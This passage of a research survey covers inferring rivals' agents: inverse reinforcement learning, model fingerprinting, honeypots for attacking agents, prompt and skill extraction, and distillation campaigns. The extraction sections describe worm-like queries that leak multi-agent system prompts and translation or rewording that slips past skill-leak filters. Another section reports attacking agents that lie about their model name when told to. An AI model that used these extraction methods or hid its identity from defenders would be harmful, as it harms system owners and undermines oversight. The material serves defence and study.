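The behavioural model is a guess, and some wrong guesses cause larger errors than others. Villin and colleagues prove that if the target is less rational than they assume, their results still hold, with an extra error proportional to how far the target falls short of optimal behaviour. But Skalse and Abate find that even a slight mistake in the description of the environment, either in the discount factor or in where actions lead, can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

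Systematic mistakes are another problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that the Boltzmann model treats every departure from the best choice as random noise. If the robot avoided the direct road because its map wrongly marked the road as closed, an observer using this model would conclude that the robot disliked the road, and more data would only make the observer more confident in that conclusion.

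A target may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can do almost as well as such a learner by assuming that the learner's latest action in each state is its best one. But no method can reliably recover the rest of the reward function. For example, a learner that has settled on the best of three suppliers may behave the same whether the second-best is nearly as good or far worse.

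An observer can recover the full reward if the learner follows the Boltzmann model and its estimates converge on the true values, because the learner then keeps choosing worse actions at rates that reflect their value. The proof assumes that the observer knows how randomly the learner chooses. For a competitor's agent that is still in training, inferring what it prefers most is therefore usually safer than inferring its full reward.

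All these models also assume that the target isn't trying to mislead anyone. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead models a network attacker that hides its intent from a defender.

### A test from economics

Analysts using inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that the target is maximising something. Economists have a method for testing that assumption first, called revealed preference. Krishnamurthy (2025) adapts it to machines in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

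The observer records the prices $p_k$ that a buyer faced on each occasion $k$ and the bundle of goods $x_k$ that it bought. Afriat's theorem, from 1967, states that the purchases are consistent with maximising some utility function (a score for bundles in which more is always better) exactly when there are numbers $u_k$ and $\lambda_k > 0$ such that, for every pair of occasions $k$ and $s$,

$$u_s - u_k \le \lambda_k\, p_k \cdot (x_s - x_k).$$

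$u_k$ is how much the buyer values the bundle it chose, and $\lambda_k$ is how much it would value one more dollar. The inequalities can be checked quickly with linear programming.

Suppose a rival's purchasing agent buys steel and copper on two days:

| | Steel price | Copper price | Bought | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | $1 | $2 | 4 steel, 1 copper | $6 |
| Day 2 | $2 | $1 | 1 steel, 4 copper | $6 |

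At day 1 prices, the day 2 bundle would have cost $9, $3 more than the agent spent, so the first inequality is $u_2 - u_1 \le 3\lambda_1$. By the same reasoning, the second is $u_1 - u_2 \le 3\lambda_2$. Both hold when both $u$'s are 0 and both $\lambda$'s are 1, so the agent passes the test.

If the bundles are swapped, the agent buys mostly the expensive metal each day and spends $9, when the other bundle would have cost $3 less. The inequalities become $u_2 - u_1 \le -3\lambda_1$ and $u_1 - u_2 \le -3\lambda_2$. Adding them gives $0 \le -3(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which is impossible when both $\lambda$'s are positive. The agent paid extra for one bundle on day 1 and for the other on day 2, so no fixed preference can explain both purchases.

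An agent that passes the test is partly predictable. If, after the original purchases, both metals cost $1 on day 3 and the agent has $5 to spend, buying 5 steel and no copper would contradict its day 1 choice. It could have bought that bundle on day 1 with a dollar to spare, but it chose 4 steel and 1 copper, which it could also afford on day 3. If it avoids all such contradictions, it will buy between 1 and 4 units of steel.

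The test does not narrow the range further, because many utility functions fit the data. One built from $u_1 = u_2 = 0$ predicts 2.5 units of each metal, while another with $u_2 = 2$ predicts 1.5 units of steel and 3.5 of copper. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends keeping the whole set of possible utilities rather than a single best estimate.

An observer may also learn very little when an agent passes the test. If both prices had doubled between the two days while the agent's spending stayed the same, any purchases would have passed, because the agent could not have afforded its first bundle on the second day. The test becomes informative when relative prices change, so an observer who can set the prices learns much more.

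### Inferring what a radar values

An aircraft can in effect set prices for a radar that is tracking it. A cognitive radar adjusts its signals and divides its attention among targets according to what it has detected. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) examines whether an enemy radar's actions are consistent with maximising a utility function and, if so, how to estimate that function and predict the radar's next actions.

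Krishnamurthy sets out one version of the problem in which a radar splits its time among several of the observer's drones. The "price" of tracking a drone is the precision with which the radar can already predict its position, so it is high for a drone that flies steadily and low for one that manoeuvres sharply. The radar has a fixed budget for average precision across all the drones. The observer changes the prices by changing how the drones fly. Each drone carries a receiver that estimates its share of the radar's time, and these shares are the radar's "purchases".

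After enough rounds, the observer checks whether Afriat's inequalities have a solution. If they do, it builds the set of utility functions that fit the observations and predicts how the radar would divide its time in response to a new manoeuvre. An adversary could use this knowledge to jam the radar and degrade its performance.

Measurement noise can make a radar that maximises a utility seem inconsistent. Krishnamurthy finds the smallest relaxation of the inequalities that lets the data pass, then checks whether noise could plausibly account for it. The observer can cap the chance of wrongly rejecting a utility-maximising radar, then adjust its manoeuvres from one batch to the next to reduce the chance that any other radar passes.

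To calculate the prices, the observer first needs a model of how the radar tracks targets and how noisy the radar's measurements are. If that model is wrong, the observer tests the radar against prices the radar never faced. The radar's designers can also respond. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022), for instance, proposes having the radar make slightly worse choices on purpose.

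### An early test in a combat game

An inferred reward can also help an observer recognise which of several known strategies an opponent is using. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification* (2021), Rucker, Adams and colleagues tried this on 36 simulated infantry battles, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. The red side always attacked head-on, while the blue side attacked, flanked or fell back. They recorded every soldier's position and health every three seconds and inferred a reward function for blue from each battle.

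A classifier given these reward functions identified blue's strategy correctly 72% of the time. One given a summary of the raw behaviour was right 61% of the time, and always guessing the most common strategy would have scored 36%. The idea is that a reward function leaves out chance differences in terrain and starting position that affect behaviour.

However, the difference between 72% and 61% is four battles out of 36. The researchers also chose part of their method by looking at which version seemed to produce the best rewards, which may have inflated the result. In seven battles the two sides started very close together, and the rewards inferred from those battles formed a separate group regardless of strategy. Many soldiers in these battles died before the game's software could carry out any plan, so their behaviour contained little evidence of one. The study is an early demonstration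 on scripted opponents and provides little evidence of how well the approach would work on today's agents.

### Recovering a language model's training goal

Developers train many language models using a reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, then train the language model to produce replies that score well. Developers normally keep the reward model secret, but training with it leaves traces in the language model's output.

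*IR³* (2026) uses a form of the maximum-entropy model to read these traces. If $\pi_0$ is the language model before this training and $\pi_E$ is the model afterwards, the reward for reply $\tau$ to prompt $x$ is

$$R(x,\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt. If training made one reply eight times as likely and left another unchanged, the first reply's reward is higher by $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Because $Z(x)$ is unknown, this comparison works only between replies to the same prompt. In practice, the method trains a network to pick out the later model's reply from several by the earlier one. An outsider would need samples from both versions, and companies often release only the later one.

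In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) measured how well a related method works. They used RLHF to train two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward by finding a scoring function that ranked non-toxic text from the trained model above toxic text from the original. On test sentences split evenly between toxic and non-toxic, the recovered reward classified 84% correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. When the RLHF had gone badly, accuracy for the smaller model fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

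These figures measure how accurately the recovered rewards predict the sentences' labels, not how closely they match the hidden reward. The recovered rewards scored slightly higher than the original, so they cannot have reproduced all of its errors. The researchers also knew in advance that the goal was to reduce toxicity, and they chose their examples with that goal in mind. An observer who did not know what a rival had trained its model to do would have a harder problem, and a commercial model's training usually combines many goals.

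The recovered rewards were still good enough to train with. On a standard set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after training with the original reward and 6.2% after training with the recovered one. Neither reward made much difference to the larger model, whose probability fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the original and 22.3% with the recovered one.

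The recovered reward was ambiguous here too. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a version of the smaller model's recovered reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. They compared eight versions that classified sentences about equally well and found that some mainly penalised toxic text while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that best suits a task. But it makes a rival's model harder to predict, since the versions could score a very helpful but slightly rude reply differently.

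## Identifying the model behind an agent and exposing its instructions

An observer who cannot infer what a language model learned to pursue can sometimes obtain the same model instead. Many agents run on a few commercial or open models. Anyone can rent most of the commercial models and download the open ones, along with popular harnesses such as OpenCode. An observer who knows which model and harness a rival uses can build a stand-in for the rival's agent and rehearse against it in private. The observer can place it in any state, as the DAgger method of imitation requires, or run it thousands of times to look for behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary use.

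The stand-in will lack the rival's system prompt and private tools, but knowing the model still helps an attacker. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) note in *AdaptPrint* that some providers hide which model they use partly to avoid attacks tailored to it, and that hiding the name does not help if outsiders can identify the model. The same identification methods can help a model's owner catch a company that uses the model in breach of its licence.

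### Recognising a model from its answers

The most direct way to identify a model is to ask it test questions and compare its answers with those of known models. LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese published in 2025, sends eight fixed questions and passes the answers to a trained classifier. According to *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, it can distinguish 42 models. LLMmap is less accurate when there is more software between the question and the model. When Wang and colleagues tested it through three coding harnesses with 24 candidate models, it identified the correct model 45% to 57% of the time.

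Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for such failures. Some of LLMmap's questions look like attacks, so a service's filters may block them, and a long system prompt can influence an answer more than the question does. AdaptPrint therefore generates questions that suit the service, such as medical questions for a medical assistant. It then puts the same questions to each candidate model, has the candidates continue the target's answers, and asks follow-up questions about those answers. AdaptPrint picks the candidate whose text is most similar to the target's. With 27 candidates and 18 system prompts, its top choice was right 80.6% of the time, and the right model was among its top three 90.3% of the time.

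Ordinary conversation can also reveal which model is behind an agent. In *Black-Box Forensics*, a "detective" agent chats with the target about everyday topics such as customer support, and a simple classifier identifies the model from word choice, punctuation and message length. It distinguished among six models with 98% accuracy after a few turns. System prompts were harder to identify. The classifier could tell two prompts apart with 91% accuracy, but with many candidates its accuracy did not get much above 63%, and each combination of model and prompt required about 1,000 labelled conversations.

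The researchers therefore also trained a network to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, which requires no earlier data from that agent. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it scores a matching pair higher than a non-matching one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. For unfamiliar prompts on the same model, AUC was 0.77 from one pair of conversations and 0.94 from 50 conversations per agent. It was 0.87 for single pairs from five real airline chatbots, and 0.81 for suspected scammers after the researchers removed repeated messages.

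Even the 50-conversation version would produce many false leads in a large search. At one setting, it caught 76% of matches and wrongly flagged 7.3% of non-matches. If an investigator compared one scam account with 1,000 others, ten of which used the same agent, the method would flag about eight of the ten, along with about 72 accounts that used different agents. This would narrow the list of suspects to about 80, but a match would be weak evidence by itself.

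### Recognising a model from its work

Two coding agents can produce the same fix in different ways. Given the same simple bug, DeepSeek V4-Pro edited the file and replied, Kimi K2.7 reread the file after editing it, and MiniMax M3 looked up related code and ran the tests. Wang and colleagues use such differences in their method, LIDAR. It sets an agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. In one task, the first test run either works normally or fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent retries, looks for a cause or changes the code.

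LIDAR identified the correct model from 24 candidates 91% of the time in OpenCode, 96% in mini-swe-agent and 99% in OpenHands. Identifying a target takes six runs, but the observer first needs reference data, which took 90 runs per model in each harness in this study. The observer also needs to know which harness the target uses and to set its tasks. A customer checking a supplier can meet these conditions, but someone studying a rival's internal coding agent usually can't. Wang and colleagues did not test LIDAR on unknown harnesses or on agents that switch between models.

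An eavesdropper on the network can infer which agent someone is using without sending the agent anything. Encryption hides the content of messages but not the size and timing of the data packets. An agent that generates images, for instance, sends a short description, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on such patterns, and it identified which of 50 agents a user was talking to with 86.7% accuracy. This method identifies the product but not the model underneath it. An observer on the network between a rival's staff and their agents could still use it to learn which agents they use.

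### Models outside the set

All these accuracy figures assume that the target is one of the candidate models. A method that always picks a candidate, such as the six-model classifier in *Black-Box Forensics*, will misidentify a new model or a company's private one without warning.

Wang and colleagues tested LIDAR on 16 models for which it had reference data and four for which it had none. It mistook an unfamiliar model for a known one 12% to 15% of the time. Screening out unfamiliar models also reduced its accuracy on the known ones, which it correctly named only 71% to 76% of the time. A stricter setting cut the false identifications to 2.5%, but LIDAR then recognised only 59% of known models. LLMmap mistook unfamiliar models for known ones 90% to 100% of the time, although the comparison favoured LIDAR, which had been prepared using four other models outside the reference set.

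Zhang and colleagues also added unfamiliar agents to their traffic data. The median F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, fell from above 0.85 but stayed above 0.80. An observer therefore has to keep collecting reference data as new models and agents come out, and should be somewhat wary of a confident identification of a recently updated service.

### How defenders can identify an attacking agent

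A company under attack by an AI agent sees only the requests that reach its servers and the commands the agent runs there. It cannot interview the agent or set it programming tasks. In July 2026 Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, identified an attacker's model as DeepSeek and its harness as Hermes Agent, but only because the attacker had accidentally exposed logs and configuration files. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) try to make the same identification from an agent's requests and commands alone.

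Their approach relies on the defender's control over what the attacker finds. The defender sets up a honeypot, a decoy server that looks worth attacking, and designs it so that different agents will behave differently there. Pasquini and colleagues call each action the server can record a "gate", and define a gate's discriminative power as

$$\delta(g) = \mathbb{E}_{c \neq c'}\Big[\mathrm{TV}\big(g(A_c),\, g(A_{c'})\big)\Big].$$

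Here $A_c$ is an attacker with configuration $c$ (its model and harness), and $g(A_c)$ gives the probabilities of the inputs it might supply at gate $g$. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if two configurations behave identically and 1 if their inputs never overlap. The formula averages this distance over pairs of different configurations.

Suppose a form offers two options, and one model picks the first 90% of the time while another picks it 20% of the time. The distance between them is 0.7. A defender who knew that the attacker was equally likely to be either model could identify it from one answer with 85% accuracy. The defender learns much more from a paragraph an agent writes than from seeing it load a web page, which every agent does in much the same way and which therefore reveals almost nothing.

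Nobody can calculate $\delta$ exactly for free text, so the researchers estimated it by simulation. They had AI agents design decoys, attack them, judge whether the resulting records could tell the attackers apart, and then revise the designs. In the finished decoys, called shibboleth traps, an agent must supply identifying information to obtain something it is seeking, such as a set of fake credentials. In one trap, the agent must name its model while setting up a connection, then submit several written change records to get the credentials.

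Agents often gave their model's real name, but in 32% of runs they declared at least one false name, often that of a retired model. One run of Grok-4.6 used 41 different names and gave its true name only once. Taking the first name given identified the model correctly in 76% of runs. The researchers raised this to 89% by skipping placeholders and a list of common false names.

If the system has no usable name, it compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. It counts sequences of two to five characters and picks the model with the most similar pattern. Adding a new model takes only a few sample attacks.

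Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models on seven kinds of attack. On the two traps that collected both names and writing, the system identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, even when the attacker used a harness or pursued a goal absent from the training data. It did almost as well using only the declared names, at 88% to 90%. Using only the writing, it was right in 36% to 54% of runs, far above the 7% expected from guessing but not enough to rely on.

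An attacker can tell its agent to lie about which model it is. In a test, six models told to conceal their identity and give a particular false name did so in 92% of runs.

| How the defender identifies the model | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 81% | 77% |
| Declared name if there is one, otherwise writing | 100% | 8% |
| Declared name if the defender has samples from that model, otherwise writing | 100% | 79% |

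The instruction barely changed how recognisable the agents' writing was. The 77% is probably optimistic because this test used six models and one type of attack, all of which the classifier had seen before, and because writing was already much more informative here than in the main experiment. The rule in the last row worked because the researchers chose false names of models for which the defender had no samples. It would accept the false name of a model for which the defender had samples, so a defender would also need to check the name against the writing.

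An agent's writing reveals little about its harness, so the researchers built a separate trap that tests how the harness handles routine work. Some harnesses hide parts of passwords and keys before the model sees them. If a shortened key comes back to the server, the defender can tell which harness shortened it. The trap also measures how long the harness waits for a slow reply and whether it runs several tool calls at once.

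With four harnesses, these tests identified the correct one in 92% of runs. In just under half of the runs, a test result pointed to a single harness, always correctly. The other identifications depended on behaviour that the model could also have caused. One of the four harnesses, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result may partly reflect the model.

The traps worked much better than planting instructions that told the attacking agent to identify itself. In a comparison using five models, the trap obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs, while the planted instructions obtained it in none of 30. Every agent that received the instructions recognised them as attempted manipulation. No agent treated the trap's request for a name as hostile during the attack, presumably because it looked like an ordinary requirement of the service.

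A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks. One was by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, and the study included neither that model nor that harness. Identifying an attacker's software lets defenders test their systems against it and follow its use over time, but it does not identify the attacker, since unrelated groups can use the same model and harness.

### Getting an agent to reveal its instructions

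An observer who has identified the model and harness still doesn't know what the developer added, including the system prompt, the workflow and the choice of tools. Agents have to read this material to do their jobs, and an observer can sometimes get them to repeat it.

Exposing instructions should be harder in a multi-agent system, where several language-model agents pass work along a fixed route, because a user sees only the first agent's input and the last agent's output. In *MASLeak*, Wang, Wang and colleagues studied an outsider who knows only the system's general purpose. The outsider's queries spread from agent to agent like a computer worm, collecting each agent's instructions and carrying them into the final output.

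The researchers built 810 synthetic applications covering 30 tasks to test extraction. The headline recovery scores are 87% for system prompts and task instructions and 92% for the system's architecture (the number of agents and the connections between them). The 87% matches the average similarity between recovered and original text for GPT-4o, the most exposed of the four main models. The other three averaged between 74% and 78%. Tools were harder to recover, with accuracy between 35% and 71%. An extraction took 8.7 queries on average.

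The researchers found that more capable models tended to leak more, and they argue that the weakness comes from following instructions well, which developers want. Some attacks on GPT-4o failed because it refused on safety grounds, while weaker models sometimes lost the stolen text before it reached the output. All four models are old, and newer ones may be better at refusing.

The attack also worked on more realistic systems. Its combined score for all the components was 79% on ten published applications from CrewAI, a framework for building such systems, and 81% on ten that experts built for the study on the commercial platform Coze. Results varied widely, and the attack scored only 23% on one CrewAI screenwriting application. The study excluded systems in which a manager agent decides the route while the system is running.

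Standard defences weakened the attack but did not stop it. Adding warnings or markers to every agent's instructions cut the attack's combined score from 74% to between 45% and 50%. Protecting every agent roughly doubled response times, and earlier research cited in the paper found that such measures reduce normal performance by more than 20%. One detection method caught only 27% of attacks. Having agents summarise long messages before passing them on reduced the recovered task instructions' similarity to the originals from 82% to 49%, though a summary may drop information the next agent needs.

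### Stealing skills

Developers increasingly package an agent's know-how as a "skill", a file that describes how to do a particular kind of task, sometimes with scripts and templates. The agent reads the full file only when a task calls for it. In *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary user could get an agent to reveal a skill. They generated 120 requests in 12 styles and tried each one up to three times on OpenCode with each of five models.

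Plain requests, with no cover story or other elaboration, produced an exact copy of the skill in 24 of 50 cases (48%). GPT-5 gave an exact copy for nine of its ten requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 for three and DeepSeek-V3.2 for none, though DeepSeek still revealed much of the content in other words. The most effective style of request produced exact copies 72% of the time.

The main target was a popular skill that anyone can download, so there was no obvious reason for the models to withhold it. The rates might be lower for a skill marked as confidential by its owner, and the tests of defences give some idea of how much lower. Adding an instruction not to reveal the skill reduced exact copies from 48% to 18%, but by a language model's estimate, about three quarters of the content still leaked, down from 91%. A more detailed instruction stopped all exact copies but did less to stop paraphrases.

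The researchers also tried screening requests before they reached the agent. Their detector caught all 120 attacks and let through all 120 harmless requests. This is encouraging, but the attacks all came from one generator and the harmless requests from one model. A determined attacker would probably write requests unlike those in the test.

A filter on the agent's replies removed every exact copy in the main test. Asking for a translation or a reworded version got around exact matching, and the judge estimated that these versions kept 85% to 96% of the content. In the paper's results, its own filter let nearly all of them through, which the researchers blame on thresholds that were too permissive. That explanation is puzzling, because the replies scored well above the level at which the filter was supposed to block them. It remains unclear how well the filter handles reworded text. An owner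 also has to stop every attempt, because a thief needs only one to succeed.

### What a stolen prompt is worth

A stolen prompt is most useful to an observer who also knows the model, because having both allows a much closer copy of the original. *MASLeak* provides some evidence of how close such copies can be. Its researchers rebuilt applications from the recovered material, and the copies' outputs were on average 93% similar in meaning to the originals'. A language-model judge also gave the copies and originals almost the same scores. However, two systems doing the same task will produce similar outputs anyway, so the 93% figure would be more informative alongside a score for copies built by guesswork.

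A few facts in the prompt, such as the owners' price limits in Anthropic's experimental market, may be worth more to a rival negotiator than a working copy of the agent. For a company that wants to sell a competing product, the value of the instructions depends on how much of the product they contain. A rival who copies them still lacks the owner's private tools, data and customers. *MASLeak* distinguishes what an attacker can technically extract from its market value, and measures only what can be extracted. Prices for skills are low so far. Claw Mart, a marketplace cited in the skill-stealing study, reports more than 2,000 listings and more than $100,000 in creator earnings, or very roughly $50 per listing. Some owners evidently value their instructions much more highly. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, has sued competitors it accuses of trying to extract its system prompt.

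There is little direct evidence on how quickly stolen instructions go out of date. *Black-Box Forensics* says deployed prompts change too often for investigators to collect training data on each one, but does not measure how often they change. How long stolen instructions stay useful probably depends on their content. A price limit loses its value once the deal closes, while a carefully designed workflow may stay useful for months after its owner has reworded it.

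Changing an agent's instructions often may not protect its owner much if a rival can easily steal the new version. At fewer than ten queries per extraction, a rival could do so every week. It could also compare conversations from different weeks to see whether the agent had changed, which is one of the uses *Black-Box Forensics* proposes for its matching method.

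## Copying an agent's abilities by training on its outputs

A rival who steals an agent's prompt still needs a model that can carry it out, and the best model may not be for sale on terms the rival can accept. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A company facing these restrictions can collect the model's answers anyway and train its own model on them. This is a form of distillation, in which the model that supplies the answers is called the teacher and the model that learns from them is called the student.

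Most distillation is uncontroversial, since developers routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. The disputes are about distilling somebody else's.

### From answers to a trained student

The developer sends the teacher prompts that exercise the skill it wants and records the answers. It discards poor answers, such as code that fails tests, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Reuters found a small case when it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, as reported in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

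What the student can learn from each answer depends on how much of the teacher's output the developer sees. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. A developer who can see all these probabilities trains the student to match them, by minimising

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{v} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

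Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to step $t$, $v$ runs over the vocabulary, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, traces this method to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and points out that outsiders can't use it on commercial models, which do not expose the necessary information. A customer sees only the tokens $y_t$ that the teacher picked, so the loss becomes

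$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

This is behavioural cloning again, with tokens as the actions.

Suppose that after editing a file, a coding agent runs the tests 60% of the time, rereads the file 30% of the time and stops 10% of the time. A student model trained on the agent's probabilities gets all three numbers from one example, while a student trained on its text sees only one choice. The two losses are equal when averaged over many samples, so the student can in principle learn the same thing from text, but it would need about 225 samples from this one situation to estimate the 10% with a standard error of two percentage points.

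Even partial access to the probabilities once revealed more than providers intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. That layer multiplies a short list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every token. Because the list is much shorter than the vocabulary, the scores follow a regular pattern. With enough scores, an attacker can work out the list's length and the matrix itself, up to an ambiguity like the one Jagielski and colleagues described. The rest of each network stayed hidden. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response, OpenAI has since retired both models, and today's disputes are about copying from text.

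Developers can also use a teacher model without training the student to imitate it. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes developers using a stronger model to clean training data and grade a student's own attempts at a problem. When the student is trained on grades, the teacher only has to recognise good answers, which the student has to find itself.

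### What a student learns, and what it doesn't

A student model learns much more from written-out reasoning than from final answers, at least on easy problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on reasoning from three commercial models and tested it on two sets of mathematics problems.

| What the student trained on | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (MATH) |
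|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview's reasoning | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The large jump on school problems started from a score below 1%, which is implausibly low for this model. The training probably taught it mostly to set out its steps and state an answer in the expected form, using arithmetic it could already do. On the harder problems, training on the teachers' reasoning raised scores by only about one to five percentage points more than training on answers alone.

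Format and style transfer so readily that some Chinese models' outputs identify them as Claude. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, attributes this to training on Claude's reasoning, from which a student model learns clusters of words along with the reasoning method. Student models can also inherit a teacher's strengths and weaknesses, a pattern that *The Whole Is Greater Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2026) calls a "style signature".

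Tool use should also transfer, because the record of an agent's work shows when it searched, ran a test or handed part of a job to another agent. Researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several programming agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model as the coordinator. But researchers have published fewer measurements of how well these habits transfer than of how well mathematical ability does.

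Broad knowledge and difficult reasoning transfer less well, especially to a small student model. DeepSeek distilled its R1 reasoning model into several versions of Qwen2.5 using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores on MATH, on the harder competition problems of AIME, and on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Active parameters are those a model uses for each token.

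| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student reached 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA, it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Anyone who tested these students only on MATH would overestimate how much of R1's ability they had learned.

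Imitation can even harm a student model that is already good. In *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026), researchers trained competent coding models to imitate frontier models' programming solutions that had passed hidden tests. This either did not help the models or made them worse, while reinforcement learning on the same curriculum improved them. The most powerful teacher is also not always the best. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students of an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote better summaries than a student trained through a pipeline built on a 120-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's student was better at classification.

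A student model can easily end up without the original's safeguards. It learns to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, and a developer collecting solutions to programming problems has no reason to include any. Anthropic gives the loss of safeguards as one of its main objections to other companies distilling Claude.

### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of extracting Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The accounts generated over 16 million exchanges.

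| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers against a rubric; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents' reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agents' coding; using and coordinating tools |

MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces the kind of training data that worked best in *The Distillation Game*. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

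Anthropic used network addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure to attribute the accounts, and says that some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It summarises this evidence but does not publish it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and has long supported export controls on chips. OpenAI and Google reported similar activity against their own models the same month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

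Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each exchange. MiniMax and Moonshot accounted for almost all of the tokens. By comparison, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens at the stage of training where a model imitates worked examples. Lambert concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that DeepSeek's share would make a negligible difference to its next model.

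CNAS's analysts use the same estimate to make the stronger claim that even a third of the total would exceed R1's set of worked examples (about 6.4 billion tokens) "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. But the companies did not take equal shares. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek took between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, fewer than R1's examples contained.

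Anthropic later accused Alibaba of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities on a larger scale. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026, or around 640,000 a day.

### The advisory of September 2026

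On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and recommends ways to detect and hinder them. The entry for Z.AI is based on the summary in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

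| Company | Period | Main teachers named | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models | Reasoning and specialised skills for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | GPT-4o for Kimi K2; Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 | Software engineering, mathematics, reinforcement learning |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude models and GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
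| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models, Claude Code | Reasoning and software engineering for M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude 4-series and GPT-5-series models | Coding and agent functions for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens taken; purpose not given |

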